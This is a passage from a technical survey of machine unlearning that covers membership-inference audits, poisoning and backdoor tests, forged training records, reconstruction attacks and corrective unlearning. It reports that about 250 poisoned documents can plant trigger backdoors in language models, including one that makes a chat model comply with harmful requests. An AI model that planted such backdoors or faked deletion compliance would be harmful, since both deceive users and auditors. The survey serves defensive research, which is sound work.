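Suppose models that never trained on an ordinary picture of a cat are 97% confident about it, while models that have unlearned it are 99% confident. For a picture of an odd-looking cat, the figures are 20% and 60%. An attacker who uses a threshold of 80% to tell the two kinds of model apart will always guess "forgotten" for the ordinary cat and "never seen" for the odd one, and will be right half the time. No single threshold gets all four cases right, but an attacker who used 98% for the ordinary cat and 40% for the odd one would always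 be right.

### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues adapted an existing privacy attack, LiRA, to make a separate rule for each example. To test whether a model has unlearned a given example, their attack, U-LiRA, follows these steps:

1. Train many models on data that includes the example, then unlearn it from each.
2. Train many other models without the example.
3. Record each model's confidence $p$ in the correct label and convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
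4. Fit one bell curve to the results from the unlearned models and another to those from the models trained without the example.
5. Calculate the same value, $o$, for the model under test and see which curve fits it better.

If the curves have means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ and standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_r$, the estimated probability that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it is

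$$P(\text{unlearned})=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a bell curve at $o$. Suppose that the means are 4 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1. A model that is 97.1% confident has a value of 3.5, which gives a probability of 73%. U-LiRA also detects excessive forgetting, because the curves separate just as clearly when the unlearned models are much less confident than they should be.

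Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on every network with 40 different forget sets, each containing 200 pictures from the same class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half to fit the curves and half to test the attack.

To save computation, Hayes and colleagues compared models that had unlearned a picture with models trained on a half of the data that happened not to include it, rather than retraining a network for every forget set. The comparison models had unlearned other pictures of the same class, so any damage a method did to the whole class would affect both groups and give the attacker little help. The researchers also discarded runs that failed a method's own criteria for success. Both choices probably made the methods look better.

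### What U-LiRA found

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78% of the time. The two strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB and a form of fine-tuning that pushes many weights towards zero. Against these, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much. For example, if the population attack were 54% accurate, U-LiRA would be between 58% and 62% accurate. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods even though it makes them look more effective than they are.

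Results also varied widely between pictures. CF-k hardly changed the risk for most forgotten pictures, and every method made some of them easier to identify than before. Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, made nearly 70% of the retained pictures in the tested class easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set makes the network fit it too closely.

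A single test can also mislead by chance. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data and tested each with U-LiRA on the same forgotten picture. U-LiRA was wrong for ten of the models, although its confidence on this picture was usually very high.

They also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 made-up ones: random strings, private details about invented people, and false answers to questions. Over ten passes of unlearning by fine-tuning, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false answers. For the random strings, it fell during the first two passes but returned to its original level by the tenth. By then, the model's loss on the forgotten strings was so high that they stood out from strings it had never seen.

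Stopping at a different time for each string did not solve the problem. Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning a string once the model assigned it about the same probability as a model that had never trained on it. But unlearning the other strings often lowered the first string's probability further, and U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate.

Stronger attacks than U-LiRA are possible. U-LiRA assumes bell-shaped results, so it could do poorly against an unlearning method that left some models very confident and others very unsure. It also requires many models, although *Attribute-to-Delete* used a version with 50 base models instead of 256.

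### Planting poison to see whether it stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a test that takes less compute. They deliberately poisoned the training data and checked whether unlearning removed the effect. They put every poisoned example in the forget set, so retraining would have removed the poison completely, and any effect that remained was a failure of the approximation.

They tested eight methods on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on film reviews for ten passes. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training or fine-tuning. They used four kinds of poison:

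- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all new pictures.
- Targeted poison makes the network misclassify particular pictures that the attacker chose in advance.
- Backdoor poison makes GPT-2 give the attacker's chosen answer for reviews containing a trigger word.
- Gaussian poison adds faint random noise to the inputs. It does no noticeable harm, but the researchers keep a copy of the noise so that they can look for traces of it in the model.

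To look for a trace, they calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the original, clean input and compare it with the noise $\xi$, which has standard deviation $s$:

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{s\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If the model has kept no trace of the noise, $I$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its average over 750 poisoned pictures would typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. In one ResNet-18 experiment, the average was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and 0.23 after fine-tuning with added noise, so about two thirds of the trace remained. The trace is too weak to identify individual pictures reliably, but it is clear in the average over all 750. Most of the methods had appeared to work well when tested with an ordinary membership attack.

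For indiscriminate poison, Pawelczyk and colleagues measured accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures after ten passes of unlearning:

| Method | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CF-k | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| EU-k | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Noisy fine-tuning, gradient ascent and NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
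| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Fine-tuning recovered between 80% and 87% of the accuracy lost to the poison, whereas five other methods left the poisoned network worse than before. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poison, which is hard to reconcile with SCRUB's gain of 14.5 points on the most heavily poisoned network.

The results also include retraining's accuracy after fewer passes, starting with 87.0% after two. If these are short runs from random weights, retraining was more accurate than every unlearning method after the same number of passes.

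None of the methods fully removed the targeted or backdoor poison. Fine-tuning typically failed against targeted poison even when the network had good general accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy could mistake a poisoned model for a clean one. Success on one task also did not carry over to another, as gradient ascent helped against the targeted and Gaussian poison in ResNet-18 but not in GPT-2.

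*MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework, also assumes that the developer has identified all the poisoned data, and its results again varied with the type of attack. One method worked with 2,500 mislabelled pictures but could not maintain the network's accuracy with 5,000.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations and test them on simple linear models. Removing poison moved the weights much further than removing random clean examples, so unlearning poison may need more steps than the budget allows. The weights also had to move in a direction almost at right angles to the gradients from clean data, so fine-tuning on the retain set would hardly move them in the right direction, just as it could not correct the weight of a word that occurred only in a deleted example. The second explanation fits the targeted attacks better than the indiscriminate ones, against which fine-tuning worked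 fairly well.

### Language models without a retrained reference

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, avoid the need for a retrained language model by comparing the unlearned model with the original. For a collection of texts $\mathcal C$, they calculate the average squared gradient for each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's loss on those texts is to that weight. If $F$ and $F'$ are the lists of these values before and after unlearning, the change is

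$$\Delta(\mathcal C)=\frac{\lVert F-F'\rVert}{\lVert F\rVert}\times100\%.$$

The test measures how much the model changes on the target material, on related material it should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. If the target is hazardous biology, the related material includes ordinary biology. A well-aimed method should produce the largest change on the target.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on four language models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP:

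| Methods | Change on target | Change on related material | Change on general text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three with almost no effect | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Four, including SimNPO | 6.1–7.6% | 6.6–17.8% | 0.2–2.2% |
| Four, including gradient ascent | 2.8–14.2% | 4.7–14.4% | 11.4–21.9% |

Only RMU changed the target more than the related material, but the difference is within the margin of error. The result also depended on the model. RMU had almost no effect on the largest model, and on Zephyr it changed the related material at least as much as the target.

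All four methods in SimNPO's group reduced test accuracy more on the target questions than on related ones, although they had changed the model more on the related material. Across the 12 methods, the two measures of how well a method targeted the intended material were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim to know which measure is right. The change in the weights may have no practical effect, or some damage may not have shown up in the answers to the test questions.

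They also trained the models briefly to test whether the forgotten knowledge would return. Accuracy on the target questions rose by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. It rose by at most about one point after the methods that had heavily changed general text, but only because those methods had already ruined the model. Resistance to relearning is therefore poor evidence of removal unless the model still works.

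None of these measurements shows whether the result matches retraining. On TOFU, most methods changed the weights' sensitivity very little. That could mean they had accurately removed the small effect of fine-tuning, or had removed almost nothing.

### What an auditor can establish

A person who asks for deletion can't run U-LiRA on a company's model, so they may want the company to prove that it has complied. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights can't prove this, because different data can produce the same weights, just as different sets of numbers can have the same mean.

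The same problem arises at every step of ordinary neural-network training, because each step uses only the average gradient of a batch. A dishonest company could look for a batch that excludes the deleted example but has almost the same average gradient, then list it in the training records in place of the real one. An auditor who repeated each recorded step would have to accept small differences, because different computers round numbers differently, so the false records could pass. The company would appear to have unlearned the example without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it worked on standard models and datasets.

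They conclude that a company can only prove that it ran a suitable algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a computer carried out a given procedure.

This argument shows that similar weights don't prove deletion, but the retrained model is still a meaningful standard. Although some selection of batches could have produced the weights without the deleted example, random training without it may be unlikely to produce them. U-LiRA runs the procedure many times to compare the likely results, but an outsider still has to trust that the company used the same procedure on its real model.

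### What a perfect match can reveal

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show how much an attacker can learn by comparing a model before and after exact unlearning. From a linear model's two sets of weights, the attacker can recover the deleted example itself. Let $\beta^+$ be the weights before the deletion, $\beta^-$ the weights after it, and $x$ the deleted input. Then

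$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\alpha x,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $C$ is the matrix $X^\top X+\lambda I$ from ridge regression. The attacker doesn't have the training data but can estimate $C$ from public data of the same kind. Linear models usually include a constant input of 1, which lets the attacker eliminate $\alpha$. If the calculation gives 0.6 for an attribute and 0.2 for the constant, the attribute's value was $0.6/0.2=3$.

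The attacker reverses a Newton step, using the curvature to calculate the deleted example's gradient from the change in the weights.

Bertran and colleagues fully retrained the model after each deletion, so their attack does not depend on imperfect unlearning. They recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures from a logistic regression model that used 4,096 features of each picture. Ordinary membership inference on a single ridge regression model of people's incomes did little better than guessing. Asking for deletion can therefore expose somebody whose data was fairly safe before.

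The attacker needs both sets of weights, not just the model's predictions, and the demonstrated attack handles one deletion at a time. If the developer removed several people's data at once, the same calculation would give a mixture of their data. A neural network retrained from new random weights should also be harder to attack, because most of the change in its weights would be unrelated to the deletion. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a protection.

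### When an approximation costs more than retraining

Another study, like Liu and colleagues', found that a Fisher-based method took longer than retraining. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) timed Fisher and influence updates on three image datasets. When they removed 20% of MNIST, the Fisher update took 495 seconds, while retraining took between 102 and 154 seconds, depending on how much data they removed. The updated network was only 10.1% accurate, no better than guessing among ten digits. On AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, one Fisher update took 695 seconds, longer than the 510 seconds of the original training. Influence updates on AFHQ took longer than retraining with every reasonable setting the researchers tried.

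Influence updates were much faster on the other datasets. On MNIST they took 15 to 45 seconds, and the network was 94.1% to 97.8% accurate, two to five points below a retrained network. The best result on CIFAR-10 took 111 seconds, compared with 1,539 for retraining, and the network was 94.0% accurate.

Finding good settings can use up the time that unlearning saves, however. Jasiorski and colleagues list six attempts at removing 5% of CIFAR-10, which took 1,692 seconds in total, compared with 1,782 seconds for the original training. The accuracy of the six resulting networks ranged from 16.5% to 88.3%, compared with 95.3% for the original.

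These comparisons favour retraining because the original runs took only three to ten passes and two of the three networks were already pretrained. The updates could save more time when the original training run is longer. But Jasiorski and colleagues judged the updates by time and accuracy, not by how closely they matched retraining, so even the fast ones may have left much of the deleted data's influence in place.

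An attacker can also deliberately increase the computation that unlearning requires. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poisoned examples whose deletion quickly uses up the error budget of certified methods such as Guo and colleagues' Newton update. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls this a slow-down attack, because the attacker plants the examples and then requests their deletion to force the developer to retrain more often.

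## Why corruption left in the retained data survives

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning with every poisoned example in the forget set. A developer cleaning up real data rarely has a complete list of the bad examples. If some remain in the retain set, the retrained model learns from them again, and an unlearning method that matches retraining perfectly keeps their effect too.

### A better approximation of the wrong model

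The mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2. If both 10s are errors but the developer has found only one, removing that one with a Newton step gives 4, exactly as retraining would. The mean of the three clean values is 2. The update is therefore perfect as unlearning, but it corrects only 1.2 of the original error of 3.2.

The *identified fraction*, $\alpha$, is the share of the corrupted examples that the developer has found and put in the forget set. If the data contains $n$ clean values with mean $\mu$ and $c$ corrupted values with mean $\nu$, and the found ones are typical of the rest, retraining misses the clean mean by

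$$\frac{(1-\alpha)c}{n+(1-\alpha)c}\,(\nu-\mu).$$

With three clean values, two corrupted ones and $\alpha=0.5$, the error is $(10-2)/4=2$. The formula doesn't depend on the unlearning method, so a more accurate method can't reduce the error.

The same reasoning applies to any model. Write $w_U$ for the unlearned weights, $w_R$ for the retrained ones and $w_C$ for the clean ones. Then

$$\lVert w_U-w_C\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert w_R-w_C\rVert-\lVert w_U-w_R\rVert.$$

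Approximate unlearning is designed to shrink the last term. As that term approaches zero, the unlearned model's distance from the clean model approaches the retrained model's distance from it. A method can get closer to the clean model than retraining does only if it doesn't match retraining exactly. In the example, a Newton step of twice the proper length gives 2.8, which is a worse match for retraining but a better estimate of the clean mean.

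If retraining on the retained data would almost always produce a backdoor, certified removal guarantees that the unlearned model will almost always have it too. The certificate limits how much more likely any set of models can be after unlearning than after retraining, including the set of models without the backdoor. Suppose that enough poison remains for retraining to produce the backdoor 99% of the time. With Guo and colleagues' settings of $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the chance that the unlearned model is free of the backdoor is at most $e\times0.01+0.0001$, or 2.7%.

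### How each family passes the corruption on

With SISA, the developer retrains the affected members on what is left in their shards, including any bad examples that nobody has found. If none of the bad examples in a shard have been found, its member stays as it was. Suppose each of 20 shards holds 25 poisoned pictures and the developer finds 400 of the 500. The developer then retrains each member on data that still includes about five poisoned pictures. Bourtoule and colleagues, who excluded poisoning from their aims, guarantee only the removal of examples that somebody asks to delete. Subtracting examples from stored totals has the same limit, since the unfound examples still count towards the totals.

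A Newton step aims for the minimum of a contaminated loss. Let $R$ be the retain set and $B$ the bad examples still in it. At the clean model's weights, the gradients of the clean examples cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{i\in R}\nabla\ell_i(w_C)=\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\ell_i(w_C).$$

The gradient of the retain set's loss is usually not zero at the clean model, so the clean model isn't at the minimum of that loss. For the mean, the clean answer is 2, where the gradient is −8 and the curvature is 4, so a Newton step moves the estimate away from the clean answer, from 2 to 4. A developer who checked for a leftover gradient would reject the clean model as badly unlearned.

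Fine-tuning on the retain set has the same minimum as retraining on it, and reinforces the errors as it approaches that minimum. If a network already gives an undetected poisoned image the attacker's label with near certainty, the gradient is tiny and training leaves the prediction as it is. If another method has removed the backdoor and cut the probability of that label from 0.999 to 0.001, the gradient is about a thousand times as large, and fine-tuning pushes the network hard towards the attacker's label again. DeltaGrad's replay also includes the undetected examples, because it removes only the forget set's gradients.

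Some methods, including SCRUB and K-FADE, directly preserve the corruption by limiting the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the retain set. Suppose this set contains an undetected poisoned picture, and the original model gives it the attacker's label with 99% probability. A repaired model that lowered this to 1% would have a divergence of about 4.5 on that picture, while a model that kept the backdoor would have none. Clean pictures don't offset this penalty, because they lack the trigger and a model can classify them the same way with or without the backdoor.

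### Corrective unlearning

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem *corrective unlearning* in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. The goal is to remove the harmful effect of all the corrupted data when the developer has identified only part of it. The developer has the trained model, the training set and the forget set, but doesn't know in advance how the data was corrupted.

The definition replaces closeness to the retrained model with two measures of accuracy. Let $\mathcal D_m$ be the *affected domain*, meaning the kinds of input on which the corruption causes mistakes, such as all pictures containing a trigger. If $M_u$ is the unlearned model, the two measures are

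$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corr}}=P\big(M_u(x)=y\mid x\in\mathcal D_m\big),\qquad
\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{retain}}=P\big(M_u(x)=y\mid x\notin\mathcal D_m\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, not the one the attacker chose. For both measures, the standard is retraining without any of the corrupted examples. A method is better if it gets close to that standard, say by reaching at least 90% of its corrected accuracy, at a lower $\alpha$.

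Goel and colleagues assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the corrupted ones, as they would be if the developer carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. Inspecting 10% of the data would then find about 10% of the corruption, so a developer who relied on inspection alone would have to check about 80% of the training set to reach $\alpha=0.8$.

Removing the effects of corrupted data doesn't require a privacy guarantee, since nobody needs to hide that the data was once there. In ordinary unlearning, a developer with enough computing power can always retrain. When some of the corrupted examples haven't been found, the developer also has to infer something about them, so extra computing power no longer guarantees success. Goel and colleagues point out that learning theory suggests this may be impossible when the identified set is small and the corruption is hard to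 detect in data with many dimensions. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the whole poisoned set has 500 pictures.

### Backdoors and swapped labels

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption, one of which was a backdoor. To create it, they turned 0.3% of a picture's pixels white in the bottom right corner and changed its label to class zero. In CIFAR-10, that means about three pixels and the label "airplane". A network trained on such pictures learns to classify any picture with the white pixels as an airplane.

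The other kind was *interclass confusion*, a test from the earlier study that introduced CF-k and EU-k. The researchers swapped the labels of half the pictures in each of two classes. The classes were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Such mislabeling can also happen by accident, for instance when annotators misunderstand how to tell two categories apart.

The corrupted pictures made up 1% of the training set, except in the CIFAR-10 test with swapped labels, where a clear effect required 10%. The researchers also tested the backdoor on PCam, a medical dataset of lymph node tissue scans labeled by whether they show cancer that has spread. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, repeated each experiment with three random seeds and measured accuracy on new pictures.

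The experiments compared retraining from scratch with several methods that need less compute. Fine-tuning updated every layer for 1,000 steps, a quarter of the number used in the original training on CIFAR-10. SCRUB also ran for 1,000 steps but pushed the model away from the forget set only in the first 200. *Bad-teacher distillation* trains the model to imitate a network with random weights on the forget set and the original model on everything else.

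Retraining removed the backdoor when the forget set contained all the poison. *MUBox* also reports that removing all the poison lowers the trigger's success rate to about 10%, the share of test pictures that really belong to the target class. But when Goel and colleagues had identified less than 80% of the poison, retraining brought no improvement, even though only 1% of the original data was poisoned. With swapped labels, retraining's results improved steadily as $\alpha$ rose.

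Fine-tuning and SCRUB also did poorly against the backdoor, though SCRUB did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was the better of the two against swapped labels. Bad-teacher distillation did poorly against both kinds of corruption, because random answers on the forget set don't help the model find the correct ones. But Selective Synaptic Dampening, which doesn't train on the retain set, removed the backdoor at low $\alpha$.

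The bad teacher's failure may depend on the set-up. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that the bad teacher outperformed their own repair method against a backdoor in CIFAR-100, though it took much more computation. They still agree that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the corruption is identified.

Ordinary accuracy gave no warning of these failures. The table shows the average running time of each method and how it changed accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 pictures, averaged over the values of $\alpha$:

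| Method | Time | Change with backdoor | Change with swapped labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 49.9 min | +0.75 points | +0.44 points |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5 min | +0.97 points | +0.79 points |
| SCRUB | 16.9 min | +0.69 points | −3.27 points |
| Bad teacher | 33.2 min | +0.29 points | +0.23 points |

A developer who retrained the poisoned network would see accuracy rise by three quarters of a point and could easily conclude that the repair had worked.

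Choosing the settings for each method was also hard, because the developer may not know the correct labels of the corrupted examples. Goel and colleagues chose settings by giving equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and to the share of the forget set on which the model's answer changed. A method therefore gets credit for any new answer, even a wrong one.

SCRUB was an exception on PCam. Retraining, fine-tuning and the bad teacher again did poorly until most of the poison was in the forget set, but SCRUB did well with much less of it there. PCam has only two classes, so pushing the model away from a wrong label pushes it towards the right one, whereas moving away from "airplane" in a ten-class task leaves nine other labels. SCRUB could come closer to the clean model than retraining did only because it failed to match retraining.

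### Why the two kinds of corruption respond differently

The labels left in the retain set explain much of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs. After the swap, half of each group has the wrong label, so the labels say nothing about which animal is which. Each corrupted picture that the developer removes tips the balance towards the correct labels. Removing poisoned pictures has no such effect, because every triggered picture that remains still carries the attacker's label:

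| Identified fraction | Cats and dogs with the wrong label | Triggered pictures left | Triggered pictures labelled "airplane" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 250 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 50 | 100% |

In the training set, no picture of a truck with white pixels in the corner is labeled "truck". Learning the rule "white pixels mean airplane" therefore causes no mistakes on the retain set, however few triggered pictures are left. The corruption survives if enough of them remain for the network to learn the rule.

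Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe this difference in terms of *regularity*, or how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. A trigger is highly regular, so the network learns a rule from a few examples and applies it to any picture with the trigger. Random labelling errors have low regularity because nothing connects them, and swapped labels fall in between. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, similarly argue that a network can learn a trigger as if it were a real feature of the data but has to memorise random errors one by one.

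Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random errors, swapped labels or a trigger, and tried to repair the network after identifying between 10% and 100% of them. They then measured how often it gave the correct answer on the corrupted training pictures. These are the averages over all three kinds of corruption and all ten identified fractions:

| Method | Correct on corrupted pictures | Accuracy on new, clean pictures |
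|---|---:|---:|
| No unlearning | 15.2% | 90.9% |
| SCRUB | 27.0% | 91.6% |
| Bad teacher | 31.2% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.6% |
| Retraining | 44.1% | 91.5% |

Retraining helped more than the methods that approximate it, but on average the retrained model still gave the wrong answer on more than half of the corrupted pictures. When the corruption was more regular, retraining's performance fell more suddenly as the fraction of corrupted data identified dropped.

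### How much leftover poison is enough

Goel and colleagues found similar trends when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the training set instead of 1%. In CIFAR-10, 0.2% is 100 pictures, the same number that remains when 1% (500 pictures) is poisoned and a developer finds 80% of them. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples left matters more than the share removed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide much larger-scale evidence for this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data, then tested whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish.

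The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues obtained similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean examples to the fine-tuning data had little effect on the attack's success.

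The poisoning experiments didn't test unlearning, but retraining on a retain set with 250 poisoned documents is the same as ordinary training on data that contains them. If an attacker plants 2,500 and the developer finds 90%, the remaining 250 are enough for this attack to work. To get down to 100, where the attack failed, the developer would have to find 96%, or 99% if the attacker had planted 10,000. The fraction the developer must find therefore rises with the size of the attack, and no fixed figure such as 80% is safe.

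The threshold probably varies. A more complicated backdoor might need more examples, and Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion weights from scratch. Schoepf and colleagues ran experiments on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. When only 100 training pictures were corrupted, retraining kept working even with a smaller fraction of them identified. They attribute this to fewer corrupted pictures being left to bring the corruption back.

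Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. After a model with 6.9 billion weights had learned to switch languages in response to a trigger, Souly and colleagues continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. A developer who fine-tunes on the retain set could expect a smaller effect, because the poison left in that set would keep reinforcing the backdoor.

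### When a vote outweighs the poison

Sharding can limit the damage from a small number of bad examples left in the data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence that works like SISA without the slices. It trains models on separate partitions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a partition based on its content, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any other example to a different partition. The poisoned example can therefore change only one model and, at most, one vote.

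This gives a guarantee for each prediction. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the result can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

training examples. The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is there because the class with the lower number wins a tie. If 16 of 20 models say "truck" and four say "airplane", five poisoned examples can at worst change the vote to 11 against 9. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it may leave one partition and enter another.

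The guarantee also covers poisoned examples that unlearning missed. If there are fewer of them than the limit, the retrained ensemble makes the same prediction as one that never trained on any of them, even though the weights of some members still differ from those in the clean ensemble.

The limit is low on harder tasks. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against nine added or removed examples, and the ensemble was 70.2% accurate. With 250 partitions, the guarantee fell to five examples and accuracy to 55.7%, because weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winning margin. On the simpler MNIST digits, the guarantee with 1,200 partitions covered 448 changes, and accuracy was 95.9%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method by letting each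 partition contribute to several models, an approach called Finite Aggregation.

Voting tolerates far more corruption if the attacker can change only the labels. Every member can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and take labels only from its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version had an accuracy of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed training labels (0.8% of the training set) for at least half of the test pictures. It offers no such protection against a backdoor, because the attacker changes the pictures too.

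For a SISA ensemble with 20 shards, the number of unfound examples makes a large difference. If $r$ poisoned examples remain in random shards, the expected number of shards with at least one is $20(1-0.95^r)$:

| Poisoned examples left | Shards with at least one | Clean shards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

With ten corrupted examples left in the retained data, the clean ensemble members are still a majority and can outvote the rest if they agree. There is almost never a clean member when 100 are left, and the guarantee no longer applies.

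The backdoor might still fail. Each member would train on only about five poisoned pictures, and if the absolute number matters as much as Souly and colleagues found, five may be too few to teach the trigger. Sharding would then dilute the poison in a way that adding clean data doesn't. Goel and colleagues retrained a single network instead of an ensemble, so their results don't show whether sharding would stop the backdoor. An attacker who expected sharding could plant more examples.

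### When errors cancel out

Leftover corruption may also do little harm if the errors point in different directions. Suppose the earlier numbers were 1, 2, 3, 10 and −6, where the last two are errors. The mean would be 2, the same as the clean mean, because the errors cancel. If the developer found only the 10 and retrained without it, the mean would fall to 0, so removing one error would make the result less accurate.

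Random labelling errors can cancel in a similar way. With *symmetric* label noise, each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If half of the pictures in a ten-class dataset are mislabelled this way, half of the cat pictures are still labelled "cat", while each of the other nine labels appears on only about 5.6% of them. The correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels go to a single other class, the limit is 50%, which is why the swapped cats and dogs were so damaging.

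A large network may still memorise the errors. Schoepf and colleagues argue that random errors left in the retain set harm the network's answers on those particular examples but don't affect its answers on others. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that their smallest sets of swapped labels had no clear effect on answers for new pictures, but after unlearning, the networks still gave wrong answers for mislabelled pictures from the training set.

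A smaller network has less capacity to memorise individual errors. Without any unlearning, Schoepf and colleagues' full-sized network gave the correct answer on 15.2% of the corrupted pictures, and one with half the capacity did so on 35.3%. But the smaller network learned the trigger just as well, because a single rule takes little capacity to store.

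## Repairing a model when some corrupted data is unidentified

Retraining on partly cleaned data fails because it treats everything in the retain set as correct. A developer can avoid this by using the known bad examples to find the others, then retraining without any of them. Alternatively, the developer can change the model directly, in a way that doesn't teach it the remaining corruption again.

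### How hard the rest is to find

To find the other corrupted examples, the developer has to infer from a few known cases how corrupted data differs from clean data. As Goel and colleagues warned, this may be impossible when few cases are known, the data has many dimensions and the corruption is subtle.

A developer may need only a few poisoned pictures to identify a simple trigger. Suppose the developer knows that the trigger is three white pixels but not where they are. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixel positions, so there are about 178 million possible triggers. If no pixel outside the real trigger is white in more than a tenth of the pictures, a wrong candidate has at most a one in ten chance of fitting each poisoned picture. After ten pictures, the expected number of wrong candidates left is at most about 0.02.

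The search is much harder if the developer doesn't know what kind of pattern to look for. A linear rule that uses all 3,072 numbers in a picture can almost always separate 50 pictures from another 50, no matter which pictures are in each group. A vast number of rules would therefore fit 50 known cases, which is 10% of the poison in Goel and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, and most of those rules would be useless on the other pictures. The theorems that Goel and colleagues cite concern the worst case, so they show only that some corruption is impossible to find this way. Researchers don't yet know how many known cases a developer needs for a given kind of corruption.

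These limits apply to learning from examples alone. If the developer has also seen the model give a wrong answer because of the poison, they can look for the training examples that caused it.

### Tracing one wrong answer to its causes

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test input that the poisoned model gets wrong, which might come from a user's complaint or from deliberate testing. The developer doesn't need to have identified any poisoned training examples.

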